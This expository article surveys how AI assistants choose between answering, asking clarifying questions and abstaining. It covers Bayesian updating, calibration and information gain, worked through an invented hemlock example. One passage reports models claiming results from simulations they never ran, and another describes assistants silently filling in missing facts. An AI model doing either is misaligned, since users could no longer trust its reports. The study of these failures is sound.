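# Asking, answering or abstaining: how an AI assistant identifies something from incomplete evidence

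## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

People often ask an AI assistant to identify something, such as a plant, a bird, the illness behind a rash and a fever, or the reason a boiler keeps cutting out. The assistant has a description, sometimes with a photograph, and the description often fits several possibilities. A *class* is one of those possible identities, such as a species, a diagnosis or a fault. A *feature* is an observable property that helps to tell classes apart, such as a blotched stem. Evidence is *incomplete* when the features known so far fit more than one class. The assistant must then decide whether to name one anyway, find out more, give a less specific answer or decline to answer.

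People leave a lot out of the questions they ask. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with photographs from Korean online communities. In one, a person asked about something worm-like they had seen in the sea off Jeju Island, which was a snail. The researchers had a language model rewrite each question to state what the person had left to context, and human annotators checked the results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones. Part of that gain may have come from the rewrites also describing what the photograph showed, which left the model less to work out from the image. The researchers had also removed questions that were easy for strong models, so the scores don't show how well models answer everyday questions.

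### Earlier forms of the problem

Naturalists worked on this problem long before computers. An identification key is a series of choices between features of a specimen, each of which rules out some candidates until one remains. In a dichotomous key, every step offers two alternatives. Most accounts credit the first one to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who printed several in his French flora of 1778. Chaffey, in *Answer*, sides with the botanist Lawrence Griffing, who credits Richard Waller's 1689 pictures of British herbs, but suggests as a compromise that Lamarck made the first key in words and Waller the first in images. A printed key has a fixed order, so a reader who cannot see the feature at step four has to stop there or guess. Multi-access keys, once on punched cards and now on computers, let readers begin with whatever features they can see.

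The parlour game of twenty questions, which Londoners were playing by the 1780s, works in much the same way. One player thinks of a thing and the others try to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If every question halves the possibilities, twenty questions can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, things. Botany One's *the scientific origins of the dictatorsitcom character game* connects Waller's key to computer programs that guess which dictator or sitcom character a player has in mind. It also points out that a key could start by asking whether the plant grows in Larry's garden and still reach the answer, given enough questions. The game is easier than real identification in one respect, because the player who answers knows what the thing is and may not lie, whereas a gardener does not know what her plant is and may misjudge what she sees.

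The closest equivalent is history-taking, the questions doctors ask a patient before examining them. Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, had physicians write down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter, again after taking the history and again after the physical examination. The letter and history together gave the right final diagnosis in 82% of 80 outpatients, according to *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients*, which also cites a figure of 41% for 243 patients with chest symptoms. How often questions alone can identify the right class depends heavily on which classes are possible.

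In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted described diagnosis as reasoning with probabilities, and *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools* credits them with making diagnosis by computer a theoretical possibility. An early attempt was AAPhelp, de Dombal's system for diagnosing acute abdominal pain at Leeds University, which *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates to 1971.

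Such programs needed their input in a set form. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that let people begin in their own words, by describing a bird or a problem that a help page would solve. The system then asked yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions from a prepared stock until it named a class. With up to five questions, it got roughly twice as many cases right as it did from the description alone. Part of the testing used a *simulated user*, a program that stands in for the person answering. This one based its answers on people's annotations of each class, while later experiments mostly use a language model. Present-day assistants have to come up with their own questions, and usually with the possible classes too.

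### Four possible actions

A gardener writes that a tall plant with white, umbrella-shaped flowers has come up behind her shed, and asks what it is. Suppose that three classes fit: cow parsley, wild carrot and poison hemlock. She will serve as the example throughout. The numbers attached to her plant are invented, and nobody should use them to identify a real one. The assistant can do any of the following:

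- Answer, by naming one class: "That is cow parsley."
- Ask a *clarifying question*, which is a request for a further feature before the assistant commits itself: "Does the stem have purple blotches?"
- Give a *broader class*, a less specific answer that is more likely to be right: "It belongs to the carrot family", which takes in all three.
- *Abstain*, which means withholding a specific answer because the evidence does not support one. An assistant that abstains and also passes the case to a person or service better placed to decide, such as a botanist at a herbarium, *defers*.

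Answers vary in how openly they state their assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a question and write up the result, sorts replies to incomplete requests into those that ask for clarification, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of having noticed a gap. "If the stem is plain green, this is cow parsley" and "This is cow parsley" name the same plant, and either may be wrong, but only the first lets the gardener check the assumption by looking at the stem.

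Asking, abstaining and deferring need separate names because each leaves the person in a different position. Much research lets a model only decide or abstain. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that this fails to separate a doubt that one more fact might remove from a case that should go to a clinician. They gave three language models 50 synthetic patients, each with the evidence at four stages of completeness, and let the models diagnose, ask for one more item or defer. In 137 of the 200 cases, at least two of the models chose differently on the same evidence. The data include the right diagnosis for each patient but no right action, so they cannot show which model chose well.

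An assistant can overdo any of the four. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe an assistant that asks so many questions that the person loses interest, another that asks none and gives a vague or very long reply to cover every possibility, and a third that fills in the missing facts from its own assumptions without saying so. An assistant that always abstains gives no wrong answers but is useless, so researchers report accuracy alongside *coverage*, the share of cases in which a system answers instead of abstaining.

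### What can be missing

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define evidence as complete when every state of affairs consistent with what is known belongs to the same class, and incomplete otherwise. For example, if an animal can swim and the candidates are shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle, the assistant needs three more features (gills, egg-laying and feathers) to guarantee that it can identify the animal. If the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough, but a turtle requires all three questions. The number of questions needed therefore depends on the class the assistant is trying to identify.

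A correct answer does not prove that the evidence was complete, because a model can guess correctly from partial information. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized language model multiple-choice medical cases with only the opening information and no chance to ask questions. It picked the right option in 58% to 69% of them, depending on the set of cases, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full record.

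Ambiguous wording is a different problem, because the request has several meanings and the doubt is about what the person wants. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) gives the example "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which can be a request for a literal translation or for the flower's Spanish name. "Is it safe?" would be ambiguous coming from the gardener, who might mean safe to touch, to eat or to leave near a dog. "What is it?" has one meaning, but a fact about the plant is missing. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, makes the same distinction between ambiguous requests, where each reading may lead to its own complete answer, and requests that lack critical information, which have no solution until someone supplies it.

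Asking a question is more likely to resolve an ambiguity than to supply a missing fact, because people can usually say what they meant but, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out, may well not know the fact. Huang and colleagues add that a missing fact is harder to notice, because the words of an ambiguous request contain its rival meanings, whereas nothing marks an absent feature and a model can supply a value for it without any sign of having done so.

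Published figures do not always reflect this distinction. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses "underspecified" for both missing parts and words with several meanings, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who use the word only for missing facts.

Some uncertainty will remain however well the assistant asks. Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into *epistemic*, which more knowledge would reduce, and *aleatoric*, which nothing would reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this distinction becomes less clear once an assistant can ask questions. The conversation so far cannot settle which plant the user has, but one more reply might. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction depends on a hidden fact with two possible values. No amount of the usual data carries any information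 about that fact, but a single observation from another source reveals it exactly. Whether a doubt is reducible therefore depends on what evidence someone can get. If the possible plants differ only in their stems, for example, a hundred more photographs of the flower heads would not help.

For the gardener, the choice depends on what she or anyone else can still observe. If the plant is still standing behind the shed, she can look at the stem, so the assistant could consider asking her about it. If seeing the distinguishing feature takes a microscope or a trained eye, she cannot supply it but a botanist could, which is a reason to defer. If she has already cut the plant down and burnt it, there may be no evidence left to separate the candidates, and the assistant can then honestly offer only a broader class or no identification.

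### Belief, loss and calibration

A shark's gills are enough to classify it, but the plant features a gardener reports seldom rule out a class with certainty, because specimens vary and people misread what they see. The assistant therefore needs degrees of confidence. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities, adding up to 1, that it gives to the classes based on the evidence so far. This is a technical use of the word and implies nothing about an inner life. The belief is called the *prior* before an answer arrives and the *posterior* afterwards.

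For each class, the table gives the prior probability that the gardener's plant belongs to it and the chance that she would say "yes" to each of two questions if it did. Question A is whether there are feathery bracts (small leaf-like parts) under the flowers. Question B is whether the stem is hairless with purple blotches.

| Class | Prior | Chance of "yes" to A | Chance of "yes" to B |
|---|---|---|---|
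| Cow parsley | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wild carrot | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Poison hemlock | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior. Multiply each class's prior by the chance of the observed answer under that class, then divide each product by the total so that the results again add up to 1:

P(class | answer) = P(class) × P(answer | class) ÷ P(answer)

Suppose the gardener says "yes" to question B. The products are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 for cow parsley, 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for wild carrot and 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.090 for hemlock. They total 0.135, so the probability of hemlock rises from 0.10 to 0.090 ÷ 0.135, or about 0.67.

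The assistant needs the chance of hemlock given a "yes", which is different from the 0.90 chance of a "yes" given hemlock. Among 1,000 gardeners with plants in these proportions, 100 have hemlock, and 90 of them report blotches. Of the other 900, 45 also report blotches. So 90 of the 135 who say "yes" have hemlock, which is two in three.

When a second answer comes in, the posterior from the first becomes the new prior. Yu and colleagues update their system's belief this way, assuming that each reply depends only on the question and the true class, not on earlier replies. They concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold in real conversations.

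The best decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probabilities. A *loss* is a number for how bad it is to make a given call when a given class is the true one. In the example, calling hemlock harmless has a loss of 100, calling a harmless plant hazardous has a loss of 5, and a correct call has a loss of 0. The losses depend only on whether the plant is hazardous, and the example treats cow parsley and wild carrot as harmless, so mistaking one for the other has a loss of 0. Calling hemlock harmless has the largest loss because that mistake can poison somebody, as can misidentifying a mushroom.

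The *question cost* is the time, effort and patience a question takes from the person, measured in the same units as the loss so the two can be compared. It is weighed against the *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from hearing the answer. *Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the class, measured in bits, and doesn't account for the loss from mistakes.

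Weighing losses sensibly this way requires probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true. *Calibration* is this agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated assistant gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. An assistant that told every such gardener 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whatever she reported about the stem, would be perfectly calibrated if those were the true shares, but it would never identify which plants were hemlock.

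## Estimating how likely each class is

The numbers for the gardener's plant came ready-made. A real assistant has to find two sets of them. One is the prior for each class, given what the person first wrote. The other is the *likelihood* of each answer, meaning the chance that the person would give it if a particular class were the true one. Yu and colleagues combine the two like this:

P(class | description, answers) ∝ P(class | description) × P(answer 1 | question 1, class) × P(answer 2 | question 2, class) × …

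The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each class's product by the sum of all the products, as before. The formula has no term for the choice of question because the system bases that choice only on the conversation, so it adds no evidence about which class is true.

This split let Yu and colleagues learn each part from separate data, without recording any conversations. For the prior, a text model scored how well a description matched a bird's name or a help page's text. For the likelihoods, they counted the answers that annotators had linked to each class. They blended these counts with estimates from the text model because the annotators had not covered every pair of question and class. One advantage of such counts over a field guide is that they include people's disagreements and mistakes.

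### Answers that overlap

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, once the class is known, one answer does not help predict the next, which Yu and colleagues doubt. The gardener's plant shows what happens when this assumption is false. A "yes" about purple blotches on the stem is 18 times as likely with hemlock as with either of the other plants (0.90 against 0.05), so it changes the odds of hemlock from 9 to 1 against to 2 to 1 for. If the assistant then asks whether the leaf stalks have purple spots and uses the same likelihoods again, another "yes" raises the odds to 36 to 1 for.

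But the spots and the blotches are much the same feature, and a gardener who mistook a reddish tinge for blotches on the stem will probably make the same mistake on the stalks. Suppose that, among gardeners who said "yes" about the stem, 95% of those with hemlock and 80% of those with a harmless plant would also say "yes" about the stalks. The second answer then multiplies the odds of hemlock by only about 1.2.

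| Class | After "yes" about the stem | After "yes" about the stalks, treated as independent | After "yes" about the stalks, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow parsley | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Wild carrot | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Poison hemlock | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

Double counting is more dangerous when the answers are "no". One "no" about the stem lowers the probability of hemlock to about 1 in 86. Counting a second "no" as independent evidence, when it adds almost no information, would lower it to about 1 in 800.

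An assistant can avoid this by treating overlapping features as a single question, or by estimating each answer's chance given the class and the earlier answers. Taking all the earlier answers into account can require a great many estimates, because ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations of answers for every class. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a method for planning questions with a language model, keeps the independence assumption for a similar reason, since it can then store each likelihood once and reuse it wherever the same question comes up.

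### Getting the numbers from a language model

Most assistants have no annotators to count, so the language model has to supply the probabilities, and the simplest way to get them is to ask for them. Arnould and colleagues have the model state the probability of each answer given each candidate, and ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. In *Value of Information*, by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), the model writes a probability for every candidate directly, without Bayes' rule, then rereads the conversation after each answer and writes a new set. Because each new set is based on all the answers together, the model could in principle detect that two of them overlap, but it could also weigh them badly.

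Models estimate these probabilities much better when they can reason before replying. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of eight fictional protein classes, told models the exact priors and likelihoods, and compared the probabilities they wrote with the correct posterior. Without reasoning, all five open models went far wrong after a few observations, ending up with over 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than a program that followed Bayes' rule. The three models that could reason came close to the exact answer when they did, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version, with no exact solution, models sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, matched the program when it could run code.

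The 2025 study *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models trained only to predict text, the larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule.

Probabilities also tend to be more consistent when the assistant asks for them all at once. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events. When they asked in separate chats, usually more than half of the sets of answers broke the laws of probability, for instance by adding up to more than 1. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 3 of 30 cases and the open model Gemma 4 in one case. An assistant that asks about cow parsley in one call and hemlock in another may therefore get probabilities that contradict each other.

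The protein models were given the true likelihoods, so updating correctly doesn't show that they are calibrated without them. An assistant isn't told the true share of hemlocks with blotched stems. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on its own, using 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and 15 models released in 2025 and early 2026. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% would score 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than guessing would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly always gave a confidence of either about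 25% or more than 80%.

A model that is right more often gets a better Brier score, so these figures mix accuracy with calibration. They also cover only the answer the model picked, but it matters to the gardener whether a runner-up given 10% is the true class one time in ten. Small models are more clearly miscalibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

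The model's token probabilities are a second source of estimates. *Tokens* are words or pieces of words, and a language model computes a probability for each possible next token as it writes. Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to reply "poison hemlock". But this is the probability of a particular wording, and the same plant can have several names, such as "cow parsley" and "*Anthriscus sylvestris*". In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that typing errors and text length can also shift this probability. Arnould and colleagues add that many instruction-trained models either do not expose their token probabilities or assign nearly all of the probability to one option.

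An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, using five open models and four sets of questions. After a bare question, the answers' token probability averaged 0.15 and was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answers, it averaged 0.73 and was above accuracy in all 20. In 8 pairings, this change reversed whether the token probability or the stated percentage was better calibrated. With the original prompt, token probabilities were still slightly better than stated percentages at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so they may be more useful for ranking candidates than as probabilities.

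An assistant can also put the same question to the model many times and count how often each class comes up. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that samples clustered on a few candidates, and that even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, often named candidates that contradicted earlier answers. This got worse as the conversation grew. A small sample can also miss a class entirely. If a perfectly calibrated model gives hemlock a probability of 0.10, as in the gardener's case, five samples would include no hemlock about 59% of the time.

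Sampling also takes extra computation, which may not be worth it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which maths problems a small model could solve. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Estimates from sampling may also be poorly calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports on a method that combines sampling with stated confidence, taking the majority answer from several attempts and averaging the confidence stated with it. Before extra training, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Training on calibration cut the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2.

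The last method keeps a short list of weighted hypotheses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model propose five readings of what the user wants and mark each from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation. Each mark is divided by the total to give the belief in that reading. The method needs no likelihoods and works with free text, but a hypothesis can fit the evidence without being probable. Hemlock fits "tall, with white umbrella-shaped flowers" about as well as cow parsley does, so the two would get similar marks however rare hemlock was in the area. Whole-number marks also mean that no candidate can outweigh another with a nonzero mark by more than ten to one, whereas a blotched stem alone should count 18 to one. Nguyen-Hien's team judged the method by the quality of the final answers and the number of questions, so the calibration of the weights is unknown.

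*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that good calibration in one of these signals does not guarantee it in another, so each needs its own check. Most people see none of the numbers and have to judge by the wording of the reply, which is a poor guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, picking the less hedged one would find the right answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

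### Features nobody mentioned

The gardener said nothing about the stem, which may or may not be evidence that it had no blotches. Peot and Shachter (2013), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, argue that what we can infer from silence about a feature depends on the question and on how readily people mention that feature. For example, a patient who answers "What is bothering you today?" with "I have a rash" probably doesn't have severe chest pain, but a patient who answers "yes" to "Do you have a rash?" has given no clue about chest pain.

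Their model uses two numbers. *Reportability*, P, is the chance that someone mentions a feature unprompted when it is present. *Reporting bias*, B, is how many times likelier people are to report on the feature when it is present than when it is absent. Silence then multiplies the odds that the feature is present by

B × (1 − P) ÷ (B − P)

For a rash, Peot and Shachter suggest P = 0.95 and B = 5, so silence multiplies the odds of a rash by 0.06. Few gardeners would think to mention marks on a stem, so P might be 0.2, which makes the factor 0.83. If we take the earlier chances of a "yes" as the chances that blotches are present, this correction lowers the probability of hemlock from 0.10 to 0.087. Treating her silence as a "no" would have lowered it to 0.012.

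Peot and Shachter tested this idea on a diagnostic program from a hand clinic where more than three-quarters of patients had carpal tunnel syndrome. They entered three symptoms of another disorder, a trapped nerve at the elbow. When the program ignored unmentioned symptoms, it rated carpal tunnel syndrome nearly as likely as the trapped nerve, because carpal tunnel syndrome was so common at the clinic. When it used the assumption that patients mention most of their symptoms, the competing disorders became more than ten times less likely. This single case doesn't show how often the method helps. People differ in how much they volunteer, and the program can adjust P and B for each person during the interview. Asking directly about a feature removes the need to guess from silence.

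### A class missing from the list

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the assistant will favour some class even when the true one is missing from its list. Suppose the gardener says "yes" to both feathery bracts and purple blotches. That combination is unlikely under all three candidates, and together they give it a probability of about 2%. Dividing by that total still puts wild carrot at 0.69, a figure that doesn't show how poorly every candidate fits the answers.

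An "other" class shows when the plant may not be one of those listed. If it has a prior of 0.05 and a 50% chance of a "yes" to each question, the two answers raise its probability to 0.40, almost level with wild carrot at 0.41. The 50% is arbitrary, since nobody can say what an unnamed plant looks like, so the 0.40 is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

When the alarm goes off, the assistant needs new candidates. In Choudhury and colleagues' method, the model proposes a deliberately varied batch at every turn, and the system keeps any earlier candidates that still fit. The system checks each new candidate against all the answers so far and drops it if any of those answers would be too unlikely for that class. A class that the model overlooked at the start can therefore be added later. If the cut-off is too strict, one mistaken answer removes the true class, but if it is too lax,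 the list fills up with candidates that the evidence has contradicted.

### Base rates

Choudhury and colleagues then treat all the surviving candidates as equally likely. That suits a guessing game, but plants are not equally common. If the gardener's three candidates had been equally likely at the start, the probability of hemlock after her "yes" about the blotches would have been 0.90 instead of 0.67.

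The prior should reflect both place and season. In Britain, cow parsley has mostly finished flowering by July, while wild carrot flowers through the summer, so an assistant that receives the same description in August should favour wild carrot.

Identification apps already use location, and they can rely on it too much. By default, iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife, suggests species that look similar and are expected nearby. In *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants*, Charron, Julien and colleagues (2026) uploaded 402 photographs of seven invasive species that are absent from Canada or rare there. They set the location to Ottawa or Ontario, or left it blank, and recorded the app's first suggestion. Naming either place made the identifications significantly worse. For 61 plants that grow around Ottawa, location made no significant difference,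 though a sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit. According to iNaturalist, the nearby suggestions include the right species in 94% of observations, but they are presumably much more likely to miss a newly arrived weed.

Filtering by location amounts to giving some classes a prior of zero, so their probability stays zero whatever the evidence. A plant given a small prior instead, such as 0.001, can still reach even odds if the evidence fits it a thousand times better than it fits the local plants.

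### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Suppose a field guide says that hemlock stems always have blotches and that the other two plants never do. If the assistant takes the gardener's answer as fact, a "yes" makes hemlock certain and a "no" rules it out permanently. But suppose one gardener in ten misreads the stem, whether or not it has blotches. Of 1,000 gardeners, 90 of the 100 with hemlock say "yes", and so do 90 of the 900 without it, so the probability of hemlock after a "yes" is only 0.50. After a "no", it is 0.012, which later evidence can still raise.

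Arnould and colleagues measured how much this matters in games of twenty questions, with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 both asking and answering. An earlier method, which eliminated every candidate that an answer contradicted, found the right candidate in 60.4% of games. They then softened its likelihoods by mixing the model's estimate, weighted at 70%, with a uniform distribution, weighted at 30%, and let it stop once a candidate reached 80% probability. These changes raised success to 90.1% but lengthened the average game from 7.2 to 12.8 turns. In murder mysteries, where the evidence is vaguer, they raised success only from 29% to 33%, a difference that could easily be chance.

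Even rare mistakes add up over a long series of questions. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested language models on answering yes-or-no questions about the subject of a short text. Five leading models were wrong in 0 to 3.5% of rounds, and their error rate did not rise as the longest games went on. At a 3.5% error rate, the chance of getting ten answers in a row right is about 70%. A sixth model was biased towards "No", which was the wrong answer in 32 of the 34 errors that all three judges agreed on. An assistant questioning someone with a bias like this needs separate error rates for "yes" and "no" answers. All these models had the relevant text in front of them, so a gardener crouching behind a shed may well make more mistakes.

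Asking the same question again can catch a wrong answer, but only if the user doesn't repeat the mistake. *LevelFirst* (2026), a study of sorting photographs into groups with a user's help, flipped simulated answers at random. Every 10% of wrong answers lowered a measure of how well the groups matched the correct ones by about two points. Repeating questions recovered some of the loss, on the optimistic assumption that each repeat had an independent chance of error. A gardener who mistakes a reddish tinge for blotches will probably do it twice, so giving her second "yes" full weight would repeat the error made with the leaf stalks.

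"I don't know" needs a likelihood too. If gardeners are equally likely to say it whatever the plant, the likelihoods cancel out and the probability of hemlock stays at 0.10. Counting it as a "no" would cut that probability to 0.012 without any evidence. The answer may even be evidence for hemlock. If the blotches are sometimes faint, and 30% of gardeners with hemlock say they can't tell, compared with 15% of those with other plants, "I don't know" raises the probability of hemlock from 0.10 to 0.18.

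## Choosing which feature to ask about

The gardener's plant is still standing behind the shed, so she could look for feathery bracts under the flowers (question A) or purple blotches on the stem (question B). The answer to either question would change the assistant's belief. To decide which to ask first, the assistant has to estimate how much it would learn from each answer.

### Entropy and information gain

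*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. Multiply each class's probability by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ P(class) × log₂ P(class)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one class is certain and highest when all the classes are equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit for two classes and 1.58 bits for three. The gardener's prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332, or about 1.30 bits, so after her description the assistant is not much less uncertain than if the three plants were equally likely.

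The information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the entropy that the assistant expects to be left with after the answer. Since it doesn't know what the answer will be, it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability:

Gain(question) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

| | Question A (bracts) | Question B (blotches) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 0.305 | 0.135 |
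| Entropy after "yes" | 0.58 | 1.22 |
| Entropy after "no" | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Expected entropy after the answer | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Information gain | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Question A provides about twice as much information about the species as question B. We can get the same figures by starting from the answer instead of the plant. The assistant's uncertainty about the gardener's answer to question A is 0.89 bits. If it already knew the species, 0.34 bits would remain on average. The difference, 0.55 bits, is how much information her answer is expected to give about the species. For question B, the difference is 0.57 − 0.30 = 0.27 bits.

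A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the class were known. "Are the leaves green?" is a poor question because the assistant can already guess the answer. The answer to "Did it rain last night?" may be hard to guess, but it has nothing to do with the species. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit of information, and it provides the full bit only when it splits the probability in half and is always correct, as in an ideal game of twenty questions.

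A "yes" to question B would raise the probability of hemlock from 0.10 to 0.67 but lower entropy only from 1.30 to 1.22 bits, because the assistant would still be unsure, even though hemlock would now be the most likely plant. Entropy is calculated the same way whichever plants the probabilities belong to, so the question with the largest information gain may not be the most useful one when one of the plants is poisonous.

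### The loop, step by step

An assistant that chooses questions by information gain repeats the same steps at every turn:

1. It proposes some questions, either from a prepared stock or by having a language model write them.
2. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, using its present belief and the likelihoods.
3. It works out what its belief would be after each of those answers, and the entropy of that belief.
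4. It averages the entropies, picks the question with the largest gain and asks it.

The assistant then uses the actual reply to update its belief and starts again, recalculating each question's gain because it depends on what is already known. If the gardener says "no" to question A, the gain of question B rises from 0.27 to 0.34 bits, because wild carrot is nearly ruled out and hemlock is the main rival to cow parsley. If she says "yes", wild carrot has a probability of 0.89 and the gain of question B falls to 0.05 bits.

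The arithmetic in the last three steps is easy for a computer once it has the probabilities. The first step limits how good the chosen question can be, because the loop can only pick the best of the questions proposed. For example, the assistant will never ask about the stem if nobody proposes a question about it.

### Prepared questions

The questions in Yu and colleagues' 2019 system came from people. One task was to find the right document among 517 troubleshooting pages from the website of Sprint, an American phone company. Experts wrote tags such as "international roaming", templates turned these into questions such as "Is it about international roaming?", and paid annotators matched the tags to documents. The other task was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to. An existing collection of annotated photographs supplied 279 yes-or-no questions and eight multiple-choice ones,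 mostly about the colour or shape of some part of the bird.

The table gives the share of cases in which the system's first choice was right. The researchers did not train the system on the annotations used to simulate users' answers. The human participants, who did not know the right class, looked at a photograph of a bird or read about a problem with a device, typed a description and answered the system's questions.

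| | Documents, simulated users | Birds, simulated users | Documents, people | Birds, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 38% | 23% | 30% | 20% |
| Random questions | 39% | 25% | not tested | not tested |
| Largest gain, ignoring the person's description | 46% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Largest gain, fixed number of questions | 71% | 39% | 53% | 37% |
| Largest gain, learned stopping | 79% | 49% | 57% | 45% |

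Random questions barely helped. Most of the nearly 300 available questions about birds have little to do with the few species that fit a particular description, so their answers are either predictable or irrelevant. The description also mattered a lot. Telling 200 equally likely species apart takes 7.6 bits of information, and five yes-or-no answers can supply at most 5, so the rest has to come from the description. A system that ignores the description also starts with the same question every time, as a printed key does.

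With people, the improvement on birds was almost as large as in simulation (25 points against 26), but on documents it fell from 41 points to 27. People in the bird test were describing a picture much like the ones the annotators had seen. People with a phone problem had to answer in terms of tags someone else had invented, and they may have understood those tags differently. The bird test was also easier than real birdwatching, because a photograph stays still while the system chooses its next question.

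### Questions written by a language model

Without prepared questions or annotators' counts, a language model has to write the questions and estimate each one's effect itself. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of doing this on 469 written patient cases from three collections, mainly with Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

They first measured how much the model depended on each kind of evidence by deleting one kind at a time and asking for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

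MedClarify, their system, tries to recover such evidence by asking questions. At each turn, the model lists five candidate diagnoses with a confidence for each. It then writes four questions, each meant to draw out evidence against the leading diagnosis and for one of its rivals, and a fifth meant to bring up diagnoses not on the list. For each question, the model writes one new list of diagnoses for a hypothetical "yes" and another for a hypothetical "no", making ten lists per turn.

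The system chooses between the five questions using a weighted sum. Half the weight goes to information gain. Another 35% goes to how much the diagnoses in the "yes" list differ from those in the "no" list, judged by their chapters in the International Classification of Diseases. A question that only separates two kinds of pneumonia scores low on this part, while one that separates a digestive disorder from a complication of pregnancy scores higher. The remaining 15% favours questions that leave the confidence spread over several diagnoses, to keep the system from settling on one too early.

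Wong and colleagues simplified the information gain by giving "yes" and "no" equal weight, however likely each answer is. This overrates questions with a rare but decisive answer. Suppose that one hemlock in ten has a mark that the other two plants never have. The gardener would report it about once in a hundred times, so the question's true gain is about 0.03 bits. With equal weights, it would score 0.66 and question A would score 0.59. The other parts of MedClarify's score may reduce this effect, but they don't correct it.

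In the main test, the researchers gave the model only the patient's main symptom and basic details such as age and sex. A second language model, which had the full record, played the patient and answered up to ten questions. For comparison, another version asked questions that the model wrote to rule out its current diagnoses, without scoring the questions. Averaged over the three collections, accuracy was about 17% with no questions, 38% with the unscored questions and 44% with MedClarify. With the complete record and no questions, it was 46%.

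So asking sensible questions added about 21 points, and scoring them added another 5.7. Unscored questions helped here, unlike the random ones in the bird test, probably because they came from a language model that had read the case and was trying to rule out a diagnosis. Such a model seldom writes an irrelevant question, which leaves less for scoring to improve. Scoring may not account for all of the 5.7 points, because MedClarify also used Bayes' rule to combine old and new confidences, and the other version appears not to have done so.

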